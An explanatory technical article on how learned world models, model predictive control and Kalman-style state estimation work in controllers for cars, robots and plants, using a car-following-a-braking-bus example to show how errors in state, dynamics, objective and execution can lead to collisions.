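# Learned predictive models in control agents for cyber-physical systems, and the risks of prediction error

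## What does a predictive model do inside a controller?

A predictive model is a function that takes the present state of a machine and a possible action, and predicts the state that would follow. Controllers for cars, robots, aircraft and chemical plants use such models to compare actions before carrying one out. For decades engineers wrote the model as equations or fitted simple formulas to measurements from the machine. Increasingly they train a neural network on recorded data instead. Either kind of model can make wrong predictions, which can lead to damage or injury when the machine moves.

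Cyber-physical systems are machines in which software reads sensors and commands actuators (motors, valves, brakes) that change the physical world. *Cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definition from an international standard, under which the computing part and the physical part jointly define how the system behaves. What a car does when it brakes therefore depends on the tyres, the road and whoever is in front, as well as on the controller's code.

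### Once round the loop

A car is following a bus through town at a distance of 12 m. Both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². The state of this system is the set of quantities that, together with the car's future actions and any disturbances, determine what happens next. These include the gap, the two speeds, and whether and how hard the bus is braking. Radar and cameras measure some of these quantities with noise and others not at all, so software estimates the state from current and past readings and the commands it has already sent. Many systems do this with a Kalman filter, which weights each new reading against a model's forecast.

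The predictive model starts from that estimate and computes what each candidate action (hold speed, ease off or brake hard) would lead to. It predicts one short step, takes its own output as the new starting point and predicts again. The resulting trajectory is a rollout, and the number of steps is the horizon. A planner scores the rollouts, with penalties for a collision, harsh braking and lost time, and picks the action whose rollout scores best. The brakes or the engine carry out that action, the gap changes, the sensors take new readings and the loop starts again.

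In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that draws on 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide this loop into six stages. They point out that the stages are functions and need not be separate modules. One neural network may perform several of them at once, which makes it harder for an engineer to find which stage went wrong. In the last stage, feedback and update, logs of what happened can go back into training, so a bad episode may distort later predictions.

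### Reacting and predicting

Many controllers work without a model. A thermostat compares the room temperature with a target and switches the heating on when the room is too cold. The PID controller, the most common controller in industry, computes its output as the sum of three terms. Åström and Hägglund (2019) explain that the proportional term reacts to the present error, the integral term accounts for past errors, and the derivative term anticipates future error by extending the current trend in a straight line. Their educated guess is that engineers install billions of these loops every year.

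The bus now brakes at full force. If the car does the same at once, both travel 18.75 m before they stop and the gap stays at 12 m. Each tenth of a second of delay shortens the final gap by 1.5 m, so the car hits the bus if it starts braking more than 0.8 s late. Suppose a PID controller is keeping the car 12 m behind. Half a second after the bus begins to brake, it has slowed to 12 m/s, but the gap has shrunk by only 0.75 m, so the proportional term has changed little. The derivative term responds to the closing speed of 3 m/s. If that speed stayed constant, the car would reach the bus in 3.75 s. A model that includes the bus's deceleration predicts contact in 1.5 s if the car holds its speed, and shows that full braking must start within 0.3 s to prevent a collision. A PID controller with aggressive settings may still brake hard enough, but it doesn't compute that deadline.

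Predictive controllers mostly sit one level above PID loops and send targets down to them, and the PID loops move the valves. Åström and Hägglund (2020), in *PID Control*, lecture notes from Lund University, cite a 2002 study by Desborough and Miller of Honeywell, based on more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 98% of the controllers at the regulatory level used PID feedback. PI control (PID without the derivative term) remains in use, although Åström and Hägglund recall that it was compared to driving by the rear-view mirror at a 1989 conference on predictive control and was expected to disappear soon.

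The standard way to put a model into the loop is model predictive control (MPC). At every control interval, the controller searches for the sequence of actions that gives the best predicted behaviour over the horizon. It carries out only the first action, then solves the problem again from fresh measurements. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, describe the calculation as working out where the process is and where it is heading, where it ought to settle, and how best to drive it there. The calculation includes physical limits directly, so the controller can steer away from a forbidden pressure or temperature before the plant reaches it. The economic case for MPC rests on this handling of limits, because the most profitable operating point of a plant often lies where several limits meet. Better control lets operators run closer to those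 limits, but doing so leaves less room for prediction error.

The controller relies heavily on replanning, because each new measurement lets it correct its last forecast. In most of the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed, the controller subtracts its prediction for the present moment from the measurement and adds the difference, called the prediction residual, to all its later predictions. If the model predicted a furnace temperature of 400 °C and the thermometer reads 404 °C, every forecast rises by 4 °C. This correction assumes that whatever caused the error will stay constant, and it makes the controller slow to reject disturbances that enter through the plant's inputs. That delay may be tolerable in a furnace, but behind a braking bus, a good part of the 0.8 s passes before the residual is large enough to notice.

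### Where the model comes from

The idea of planning, acting briefly and planning again appeared in an optimal-control textbook in 1967, but the process industries put it into practice. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) reprints the 1969 thesis proposal in which Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, described one of the first versions, which already included feedback to compensate for prediction errors. Cutler tried the method in 1973, when a strike kept him inside a New Orleans refinery for three or four months. He was a process manager, so he didn't need permission. Vendors reported 4,542 applications by mid-1999, and most of those classified by industry were in refining and petrochemicals. *Teaching model predictive control* describes the later spread to power systems, robotics and aerospace. Learned models of an agent's surroundings have a separate origin.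 In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed training an agent using recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory of earlier inputs, to predict future states, and he introduced the term "world model" for these networks. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea with agents that learned to drive virtual cars and play video games inside simulations they generated themselves.

Refineries used models fitted to data from the start, mainly because of cost. Aerospace engineers could afford accurate equations for their vehicles, but process units differ so much from one another that, as Qin and Badgwell explain, the cost of deriving a model of each from physics and chemistry is hard to justify. Refinery engineers instead made 8 to 15 step changes to each input, testing around the clock for 5 to 15 days, and fitted a model to the recorded response.

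In other cases the equations do not exist, or leave out something important. No law of physics predicts when a bus driver will brake for a pedestrian, and the equations for a robot's arm don't describe the crumpled bag it is about to pick up. Learned models can also be faster. A detailed simulation of airflow or of deforming material can take far longer than the fraction of a second in which a controller has to act, and a network trained to approximate the result may be much quicker. But some learned models are still too slow, because MPC runs its model many times for each decision. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, calls the computing load a major bottleneck that keeps large world models from planning in real time. One remedy is to predict in a latent state, a compact internal description that the network learns and whose numbers need not correspond to physical quantities.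 PlaNet, an early system of this kind, planned from camera images in this way. The drawback is that an engineer can't just look at the latent state to check whether it still represents something important, such as the bus.

A learned model also has no stated conditions under which it holds. Equations come with conditions that people can check, such as a rigid body, a dry road or speeds below some limit. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between simulators. One built on physics may come with explicit assumptions about its validity, while a learned one depends on assumptions about its data and how far they generalise. Qin and Badgwell made the point about plant models two decades earlier. A model fitted to test data mainly interpolates between the data points, and engineers should not expect accurate predictions outside their range. A model derived from mass and energy balances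 costs more but holds over a much wider range of conditions.

They also describe how the neural networks of the time failed outside their training data. The derivatives of a network with S-shaped (sigmoid) units fall to zero there, so the model predicts that changing an input has no effect. A planner using the model in that region would rate every action as equally good. One commercial product, Aspen Target, computed a confidence index during operation and gradually switched off the neural part of its model when the index was low, leaving only a linear model.

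In practice, most models combine physics and data. Engineers calibrate physical equations on test data, and they correct fitted models where they know some physics, such as the sign of an effect. *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the move from MPC towards controllers with no explicit physical model as replacing physics with data. It argues for a hybrid, because going all the way to data sacrifices the interpretability and assurance that safety-critical systems need. In the car example, equations can describe the car's own braking well enough if somebody estimates the grip of the road, and a learned model can predict the behaviour of the bus, for which there are no equations.

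### Four kinds of error

If the car hits the bus, the predictive model is only one suspect. Wang and colleagues separate errors in the state, the dynamics, the objective and the execution, partly to stop investigators from blaming the model for every collision. (They add a fifth mechanism, in which the planner seeks out predictions that the data do not support; it needs a flawed model to work on.)

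A wrong state estimate makes predictions wrong even when the model is perfect. If the software puts the bus 12 m ahead when the true gap is 9 m, every predicted gap will be 3 m too large from the first step, and the planner will work with 0.8 s of slack when the car has only 0.6 s.

A prediction can be wrong even when it starts from a correct estimate. Suppose a bus has just begun to brake, and the model predicts gentle braking at 2 m/s² when the bus is braking at 6 m/s². The controller evaluates the plan "hold speed for one second, then brake fully". In the rollout, the gap never falls below 10.5 m, so the plan looks safe. On the road, the car hits the bus at 6 m/s after 2.5 s, just as the bus comes to rest. Replanning can prevent the collision, but only if a corrected prediction triggers full braking within the first 0.8 s.

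The planner can also choose badly when the model is right, because the cost function misvalues the predicted outcomes. Full braking at once leaves the car 12 m behind the stopped bus. Full braking after 0.75 s leaves it 0.75 m behind, and another 0.05 s of delay would bring it into contact with the bus. If the cost function penalises contact and lost progress but not a narrow gap, the planner will choose the later braking, however accurate the model is.

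In a case of faulty execution, the estimate, prediction and valuation are all correct and the controller commands full braking at the right moment, but the brakes take 0.3 s to respond, which adds 4.5 m to the stopping distance. Whether this is an execution error or a prediction error depends on what the model is meant to cover. If its designers meant it to include brake lag, the delay is a prediction error.

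Errors of different kinds add up. The 3 m error in the gap and the 0.3 s lag in the brakes together use 7.5 m of the 12 m, and a prediction that delays the decision by another 0.3 s uses the remaining 4.5 m. Each error alone would have left the car stopped well clear of the bus, so tests of one component at a time could pass every component.

Many errors do no harm. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as whether a plan counts as feasible or which plan ranks as safest. Misplacing the bus by 10 cm usually won't change the choice of action, but a slight error in predicting when the bus will brake can reverse it. Average prediction accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors, so it is a poor guide to safety.

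### Three uses of a model

So far the model has been part of the running controller, where a planner uses it before every action. Wang and colleagues distinguish this use, planning during operation, from two others in which prediction errors affect the car's driving in a different way. An advantage of planning during operation is that the errors can be monitored, because the sensors soon show what actually happened after each prediction.

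Designers can also use the model to train a policy, a function that maps a state directly to an action without any search. Dreamer, a successor to PlaNet, learned its behaviour from trajectories generated by its world model. Engineers could train a car's policy on millions of simulated buses without putting anyone at risk, and the car could then react on the road with a single quick calculation. The policy may no longer use the model after training, but it keeps the model's biases. If the simulated buses only braked gently, the policy will have learned to follow too closely. Since the car may no longer make explicit predictions on the road, engineers may have no residual to alert them to the problem.

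The remaining use is to judge another controller. The model simulates how a candidate controller would behave, generates test situations or ranks one controller against another, but sends no commands itself. Waymo, the robotaxi company, adopted Google DeepMind's world model Genie 3 in February 2026 and used it to build a simulator that produces matching camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data for events its cars rarely encounter. Wang and colleagues argue that the value of such evidence depends on whether the simulated conditions cover those of real operation, and on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under test. For example, if the evaluator and the controller both learned from recordings in which no bus braked hard, the evaluator will pass a controller that follows buses too closely.

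## How does the agent know the current state?

Every rollout starts from an estimate of the state. A system is partially observable when its sensors don't reveal the whole state, as with the car behind the bus. The fullest summary of the agent's past readings and commands is a belief, which is a probability for each possible state.

Bayesian filtering updates the belief in two steps. The prediction step uses the model to work out where the last action would lead from each previously possible state, and distributes that state's probability over the predicted outcomes. The correction step uses Bayes' rule to multiply the probability of each predicted state by the likelihood of the new reading in that state, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

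Suppose the model gives a 10% chance that the bus has started to brake in the last tenth of a second, and the camera then reports brake lights. The camera does this 95% of the time when a bus is braking and, because of low sun, 5% of the time when it isn't. The probability that the bus is braking and the camera reports it is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the probability of a false report is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. Given the report, the probability of braking rises to 0.095/0.140, or about 68%, and the next prediction starts from this updated estimate.

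### One update of a Kalman filter

For most machines, a calculation over every possible state would take far too long. The Kalman filter avoids it by assuming that the model is linear and that all noise follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The belief is then a bell curve too, and for a single quantity such as the gap, two numbers describe it: the estimate *x* and its variance *P*. The prediction step is

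x⁻ = x + d  and  P⁻ = P + Q,

where *d* is the change in the gap that the model expects, *Q* is the variance that the model's own errors add in one step, and the minus sign marks a value from before the new reading. The reading *z* has noise of variance *R*. The correction step is

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R),  x = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻)  and  P = (1 − K)P⁻.

The difference z − x⁻ is the prediction residual. The Kalman gain *K* is the fraction of the residual that the filter adds to its estimate.

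Say the model predicts a gap of 12 m with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 m), and the radar reads 10 m with a variance of 1. The gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The residual is −2 m, so the new estimate is 12 − 0.8 × 2 = 10.4 m, and its variance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The estimate is closer to the radar reading because the radar is more accurate. The estimate's variance is lower than either source's because it combines information from both.

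The equations also give the residual's expected variance, P⁻ + R = 5. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.2 m, so a residual of −2 m is ordinary. A much larger residual would suggest that something is wrong, so engineers also use the residual as a warning signal.

### An overconfident filter

Engineers choose *Q* and *R*, and a bad choice can make the filter give almost no weight to correct measurements. Suppose an engineer sets *Q*, the assumed variance of the model's errors, far too low, so that the predicted gap of 12 m has a variance of 0.04 instead of 4. The gain falls to 0.04/1.04, about 0.04, and the same radar reading moves the estimate only from 12 m to 11.92 m. If the true gap is 10 m, the estimate is off by 1.92 m, while the filter reports a standard deviation of 20 cm.

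More readings correct the overconfident filter only slowly. If the true gap stays at 10 m, every reading is exactly right, and *Q* is zero, the filter still estimates the gap at 11.4 m after ten readings, and it needs 25 to halve its initial error and reach 11 m. The filter with the correct starting variance is within 5 cm of the true gap after ten. At ten readings a second, 25 readings take 2.5 s, about three times the 0.8 s within which the car must start braking.

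The filter doesn't detect this mistake by itself, because the formulas for *K* and *P* don't use the readings. Even a long run of large residuals leaves the reported variance unchanged, so detecting the mistake requires a separate check that compares the residuals with that variance. Setting the variance too high brings the gain close to 1, so the estimate jumps with the noise in each reading and the brakes respond to gaps that never existed.

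### The learned counterpart

A Kalman filter needs somebody to name the state variables and write down how they change. With camera images that is often impractical, and a neural network can learn both. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced PlaNet together with the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which they compare to a non-linear Kalman filter. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, describe it as a dominant architecture for agents that learn a model from images. One cycle has three steps:

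- A recurrent network updates a memory from the previous memory, latent state and action: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
- The transition network predicts a distribution for the new latent state from that memory alone: p(s_t | h_t).
- A second network, the encoder, corrects the prediction with the new image o_t: q(s_t | h_t, o_t).

The memory *h* is deterministic, and the agent samples the latent state *s* from the distribution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that *h* carries memory and *s* captures uncertainty. Hafner and colleagues found that planning worked well only with both. A fully random state tends to lose information over many steps, while a fully deterministic one can't represent several possible futures.

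Training adjusts all the networks together on recorded sequences. One part of the loss is the squared pixel error between the camera image and a decoder's reconstruction of it from the latent state. The other part penalises the distance between the predicted distribution and the corrected one. This trains the transition network to predict the corrected distribution, and it penalises the encoder for storing information that the transition network couldn't have predicted.

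While the machine runs, a new image corrects the latent state at every step. A rollout has no new images, so the transition network runs alone from the last corrected state. Berger and colleagues therefore distinguish "prior" rollouts, which use only the transition network, from predictions that restart from a corrected state at each step. Good accuracy in these restarted predictions is only weak evidence of accuracy in prior rollouts, which planners depend on.

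Unlike the Kalman filter, the RSSM has no *Q* or *R* for an engineer to inspect. Its encoder has learned how far to adjust the state estimate in response to an image, and nothing guarantees that the adjustment will be sensible for images unlike those in training.

### What the latent state leaves out

PlaNet's images measure 64 by 64 pixels. A distant pedestrian who covers four of those 4,096 pixels makes up about a thousandth of the image. If such a pedestrian appears in one training frame out of a thousand, she accounts for about a millionth of the pixels in the loss, so leaving her out barely increases the loss. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists other things that are small in the image but can determine which action to take, including thin obstacles and the contact between a gripper and an object.

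Some newer world models, called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), never rebuild the image. Their encoder and predictor are trained only to make the predicted next latent state match the encoded one, with an extra term that keeps the latent states from all becoming the same. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested a JEPA in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal and a block may stand in the way. The encoder received the ball's position and velocity, plus camera images that showed the block. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. They then trained a safety filter on the model's latent states. The filter checks each proposed push and brakes the ball instead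 if it predicts a collision.

The filter didn't distinguish the two scenes in any of the 600 pairs, because their latent states were almost identical. When Mootz and colleagues added labels of safe and unsafe outcomes to the world model's training, the filter separated 10% of the pairs. A small separate encoder that they trained only on those labels raised the figure to 86%, so the images did contain the information needed. The first filter's overall error rate didn't reveal the problem. It accepted about 2% of dangerous pushes, as the researchers had intended, but 15% of those that were dangerous because of the block. These figures come from one environment and one world model.

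That world model was designed to fix a different omission, in which the encoder leaves out a system's unstable modes. These are the directions in which a deviation does not die out by itself. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) studied systems that need constant correction, such as a pole balanced on a cart. They proved that, in the linear case, a controller can stabilise the system from the latent state only if the encoder keeps every unstable mode. They also proved that the usual JEPA training loss can reach its minimum with all of these modes missing.

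Suppose a system has two quantities, one that grows by 10% per step unless the controller corrects it and one that halves each step. An encoder that keeps only the shrinking quantity can predict its own next latent state perfectly, so the training loss does not penalize it for omitting the other. Meanwhile, an undetected deviation of 1 cm in the growing quantity reaches more than a metre in 49 steps.

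Toso and colleagues' remedy is to train another network to reconstruct the actions from the first and last latent states of a sequence, which forces the encoder to keep whatever the actions can change. Mootz and colleagues trained their model with this remedy, and the block still disappeared, probably because pushing the ball doesn't move the block, so the actions can be reconstructed without it.

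Velocity is also often lost from the state estimate, and the car needs it to know how fast it is closing on the bus. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports that models trained on pixels had trouble recovering velocity even in simple simulated tasks without randomness. Supplying the velocity directly improved their predictions, but they still did worse than models trained on the true state. Some of the pixel-trained models controlled their tasks successfully anyway, so good task performance is weak evidence that the state estimate is complete.

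In other cases the camera never shows the important quantity. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. The filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary colour camera, but never failed when it also had an infrared camera.

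Kim and colleagues contrast this with classical estimation. An engineer who writes a Kalman filter for the pan includes temperature as a variable, and if no sensor measures it, the variance of its estimate stays large. They call this a known unknown. The learned model may have no variable for temperature, so it can't represent uncertainty about it. A routine accuracy test can also miss the gap. A simple classifier on the colour camera's features labelled 87% of moments correctly as safe or unsafe, mainly because most moments were safe. When the researchers weighted the two classes equally, its accuracy fell to 63%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

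### Occlusion, delay and wrong labels

A complete set of state variables still goes wrong when readings are missing, late or attached to the wrong kind of object.

If a lorry hides the bus, a Kalman filter keeps predicting the bus's position without readings to correct it, and the variance of its estimate grows by *Q* at each step. With *Q* at 0.2 m² and ten steps a second, a variance of 0.8 m² grows to 2.8 m² after one second, which is a standard deviation of 1.7 m. Because the filter tracks this growing uncertainty, it gives a large weight to the first reading after the lorry has passed.

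Learned video models don't necessarily keep track of an object once it is hidden. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, hid a moving ball from V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, and checked whether its prediction for the hidden region looked more like a scene with the ball or one without it. For the mid-sized version of the model, the prediction favoured the ball in 92% of scenes at the moment it disappeared and in none 0.27 s later. Predictions were better for a ball at rest, but the three versions of the model still favoured the ball in only 13 to 41% of scenes on average.

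The result changed after the predictor was trained on videos in which part of the picture disappeared partway through. It then continued to represent the moving ball for 1.1 s, although by 0.8 s it mostly placed the ball where it had last been visible. For a cyclist hidden behind a bus and moving at 5 m/s, that would be an error of 4 m after 0.8 s. Xie and Alanwar used computer-rendered scenes and didn't test the version of V-JEPA 2 that takes actions as input. An RSSM also has a recurrent memory, and PlaNet could control a cart that sometimes left the picture. How long such a memory lasts depends on what the training data required it to retain.

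Because of sensor delay, every reading describes the past. Half a second after the bus starts full braking, the gap is 11.25 m and the car is closing at 3 m/s. A reading that took 0.2 s to pass through the sensor and its software still shows 11.73 m and 1.8 m/s. Averaging more readings won't remove this error, because they are all late. If the readings carry accurate time stamps, the filter can correct its estimate for the moment of measurement and then predict forward to the present. This corrects the estimate to the extent that the model predicts those 0.2 s accurately, but the car has still lost 0.2 s of its 0.8 s.

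Tracking software usually predicts the motion of a pedestrian, a bus and a signpost with different equations, so misclassifying an object can make the estimate of its position less accurate. Suppose the software labels a cyclist riding at 5 m/s as a fixed roadside object. The model predicts no movement, and because fixed objects hardly move, the filter uses a low gain, say 0.1. With ten readings a second, the estimate settles 4.5 m behind the cyclist, even though every position reading is correct. The equations can also be wrong when the label is right. For example, an articulated bus bends in the middle, so equations for a rigid vehicle can mispredict its motion, and a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of one in San Francisco in 2023.

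### How accurate does the estimate have to be?

That depends on how close the alternatives are. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, measured it in simulation for robot arms that handle household objects. A neural network proposed several short action sequences, and a safety filter tried them out in an exact copy of the simulation and picked one that broke no safety rule, such as moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm. With exact object positions, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by at least 11.5 percentage points in every combination of robot policy and benchmark. When Bolla gave it positions with a median error of 3.18 mm, it lost 70% of that gain on one benchmark and 34% on another. (Part of the loss arose because the wrong positions made some objects seem to have passed the 5 mm limit already, so the filter could no longer flag new violations.)

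Detecting an unsafe action required much less accuracy than choosing a safe one. On the first benchmark, with a median error of 2.35 mm, the filter still flagged most unsafe proposed actions, but its success rate at picking a safe alternative fell from 100% to 61%, compared with 28% by chance.

The median error was also a poor guide to how much of the safety gain was lost. A network that estimated positions from images had a median error of only 0.56 mm on bystander objects, but one estimate in ten was off by 3.4 mm or more, and errors were larger still on the objects the robot was handling. The agent kept 6.5 percentage points less of the safety gain with this network than with artificial Gaussian noise of about the same median. These results come from a single-author workshop paper on simulated tasks, and the millimetre figures apply only to those tasks. A car has more room for error, but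 even a small error at the start of a rollout can be harmful because it can grow as the prediction continues.

### Estimating and controlling separately

Engineers usually build the estimator and the controller as separate parts. This doesn't reduce performance in the classical case where the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the objective is quadratic (it penalizes the square of each deviation). The best possible controller is then a Kalman filter, which estimates the state, followed by the controller that would be best if the state were known exactly. This result is called the separation principle. Using the estimate as though it were the true state is called certainty equivalence, and it is optimal in this case.

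In the car example, suppose the target gap is 12 m and the filter's estimate is 10.4 m with a variance of 0.8. The expected squared deviation from the target is 1.6² + 0.8 = 3.36. The controller can reduce the first term by closing the 1.6 m shortfall. It can't affect the second, because in a linear system *Q* and *R* determine the variance, whatever the controller does. The best action is therefore the same as if the gap were known to be 10.4 m.

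Learned control of cars and robots violates each of these conditions. The cost of a collision isn't quadratic. If a plan leaves a predicted margin of 0.5 m and the standard deviation is 0.9 m, a certainty-equivalent controller treats the plan as free of contact, although the chance of contact is about 29%. The variance also depends on the actions, since a car's sensors can see more from some positions than from others. In a nonlinear system, the average of the possible outcomes differs from the outcome of the average state. The principle also assumes that both halves use the correct model.

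Even in the linear case, a lot depends on that last assumption. The combination of a Kalman filter and an optimal controller is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. It was used in the space programme and in aircraft design, where good models were often available (Bernhardsson and Åström, *Control System Design*, lecture slides). When the controller can measure the whole state, the system stays stable as long as the actuators have at least half the effect that the model assumes, with no upper limit. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that no such margin is guaranteed when a filter has to estimate the state.

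Doyle, then at Honeywell, proved it with a system of only two state variables. Let *m* be the actuator's true strength divided by the strength in the model, so that *m* = 1 means the model is right. Doyle showed that the system is unstable whenever

m > 1 + 1/(df),  where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Here *q* sets how heavily the controller's objective penalises deviations relative to control effort, and *σ* is the intensity of the disturbances. When both are 1, the system becomes unstable if the actuator is 5.6% stronger than the model assumes, and when both are 1,000, a 0.09% difference is enough. The filter predicts the effect of each command using the wrong strength, so its estimate of the state is wrong. The controller then acts on that estimate, and its next command adds to the error.

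This counterexample shows that an LQG design can be optimal without being robust, though not every LQG design is fragile. Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design. He also suggested designing the filter for extra, fictitious noise. In his example, assuming noise that enters at the same point as the actuator's command restores the margin, because the filter then relies less on its prediction of the command's effect. The estimate is no longer optimal for the nominal model, but the system tolerates errors in that model.

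### Acting to find out

Outside the linear case, certainty equivalence also means that the planner will never spend time or effort on getting a better view, because it treats its estimate as certain and so assigns no value to new information.

Suppose a bus has parked at the kerb and the car has to get past. There is a 10% chance that a pedestrian is standing in front of the bus, out of sight. Driving past carries a penalty of 0 if nobody is there and 100 if somebody is. Waiting for the bus to leave carries a penalty of 8. The car can also creep forward until its camera has a view round the bus, for a penalty of 1, and then decide whether to pass or wait.

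A planner that treats the most likely state as certain assumes an empty road and drives past, at a true expected cost of 10. A more careful planner averages over both possibilities but still compares fixed sequences of actions. It calculates an expected cost of 10 for driving past and 8 for waiting. In its calculation, creeping forward only adds 1, because the actions that follow are the same whether or not a pedestrian comes into view, so it waits. Only a planner that accounts for what it will observe finds the best plan, which is to creep forward, then drive on if the road is clear and wait if it isn't. The expected cost of this plan is 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.8.

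PlaNet also falls short of this. For each candidate sequence of actions, it samples one trajectory from its current belief and adds up the predicted rewards. It doesn't use its image decoder in planning, so no rollout contains a future image that could change a later action. The agent replans at every step, so it still benefits when an action it chose for other reasons happens to reveal new information.

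Control theorists call the problem of steering a system while learning about it dual control. Exact solutions can be computed only for small problems, because the planner has to consider every observation that might follow every action. Designers often program cautious behavior by hand instead, for example with a rule that makes a car slow down beside a parked bus.

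## How does the agent learn its model and plan with it?

Engineers train the predictive model on recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action the machine took in it, and the state one time step later. Suppose the car logs ten transitions a second while it holds its speed behind the braking bus. One transition begins with a gap of 11.25 m, the car at 15 m/s and the bus at 12 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 10.92 m and the bus has slowed to 11.4 m/s.

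Training adjusts the weights θ of a network *f* to minimise the one-step loss, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded next states over all *N* transitions:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖s_{i+1} − f_θ(s_i, a_i)‖².

A model that ignored the braking would predict a gap of 10.95 m and a bus speed of 12 m/s for this transition, so it would be wrong by 3 cm and 0.6 m/s. The loss adds the squares of these errors, so the penalty for missing the braking depends on how the engineer scales each quantity.

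Squared error also works badly when the same situation can have several outcomes. Suppose the bus brakes at 6 m/s² in a third of the recordings and keeps its speed in the rest, and nothing beforehand distinguishes the two cases. The prediction with the lowest loss is the average, 2 m/s². No bus in the data braked at that rate, and this same wrong prediction made the car hold its speed for too long in the earlier example.

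Some networks predict a mean μ and a variance σ² instead of a single value. For one quantity with a recorded next value *s′*, their loss is

(s′ − μ)²/σ² + log σ².

The first term penalises an error less when the predicted variance is large, and the second keeps the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. For the bus, the best values are a mean of 2 m/s² and a standard deviation of about 2.8 m/s². The planner can now account for the uncertainty, but the model still predicts gentle braking as the most likely outcome. A model must predict separate outcomes to represent a one-in-three chance of hard braking.

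A low one-step loss doesn't guarantee good control. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across repeated training runs of a model with different random seeds, one-step error on held-out data was almost uncorrelated with how often the planner succeeded.

### Collecting the transitions

In simulation, an agent can gather its own data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) introduced PETS, which starts with one trial of random actions. It trains a model on the resulting transitions, plans with that model for another trial, adds the new transitions to the data and trains again. PlaNet does much the same but adds a little random noise to its planned actions. The agent has to repeat the cycle because random actions rarely lead to the states that a competent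 controller visits. For example, random pushes don't keep a pole upright, so the model learns little about upright poles until a planner has begun to balance one.

Learning this way involves many failures, which are expensive on a real machine. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes PEARL, a variant of PETS for cutting emissions that is meant to learn more from each measurement. The agent first explores the states where its predictions have the highest variance, and only then plans for reward. In a plant, that would mean deliberately running the equipment in the conditions that the model predicts worst. Refinery engineers also disturb the process during step tests, but they choose the steps themselves.

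Robotics researchers often train the model on recordings of people operating the robot. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA 2-AC on less than 62 hours of video of a remotely controlled robot arm. They cut the video into four-second clips at four frames a second, and defined each action as the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening from one frame to the next. The clips weren't labeled by task or success. Failed attempts stayed in the data, which is useful because planning also requires predicting what bad actions lead to.

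Engineers can also generate the data in a simulator. In *SkyJEPA*, Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. They simulated 20,000 ten-second flights, about 55 hours in total, with 500 versions of the drone that differed in mass, drag, motor response and other properties. Two kinds of controller flew these drones. One was a sampling planner of the type that would later use the model, so the data included the kinds of actions such a planner tries.

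Adding training data reduced the model's error a lot at first, then very little. On a combined measure across all the state variables, the error was 5.4 with 1,000 training samples, 1.9 with 100,000, 1.5 with a million and 1.4 with 1.5 million. A model trained in a simulator also can't learn effects that the simulator's equations leave out. Rao and colleagues suggest training on real flights to capture the aerodynamic and motor effects that become stronger at high speed.

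### What each kind of model predicts and omits

Gaussian processes were long a common choice when data was scarce. A Gaussian process bases its prediction on the recorded transitions most similar to the current one, and gives a variance that grows as the similarity falls. The best-known agent of this kind, PILCO, learned to swing up a pole on a real cart from a total of 17.5 s of experience, according to *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015). The usual versions assume that the system changes smoothly, so they are poorly suited to contact, as when a gripper touches a table and the force on it jumps from zero. Computation time also grows with the cube of the amount of data, so twice as much data takes eight times as long to process.

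PETS replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks. Each network predicts a mean and a variance and is trained on a different random resample of the data. Disagreement among the five measures epistemic uncertainty. On a simulated running robot, PETS needed an eighth as much experience as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization, two methods that learn a policy without a model. Chua and colleagues also tested simpler versions on four simulated tasks. A single network without a variance performed worst, and a Gaussian process did slightly better than PETS only on the simplest task, a pole on a cart. PETS predicts only the state variables that an engineer has listed. If the list for the car leaves out the grip of the road, the model has to treat dry and icy roads as the same.

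PlaNet and Dreamer learn their own state variables, called the latent state, from images. These variables may leave out anything that covers only a few pixels. Both agents train a network to predict the reward, the score that the agent tries to maximise, directly from the latent state. Hafner and colleagues reported that, on simulated tasks, PlaNet needed on average 200 times less experience than A3C, a model-free method.

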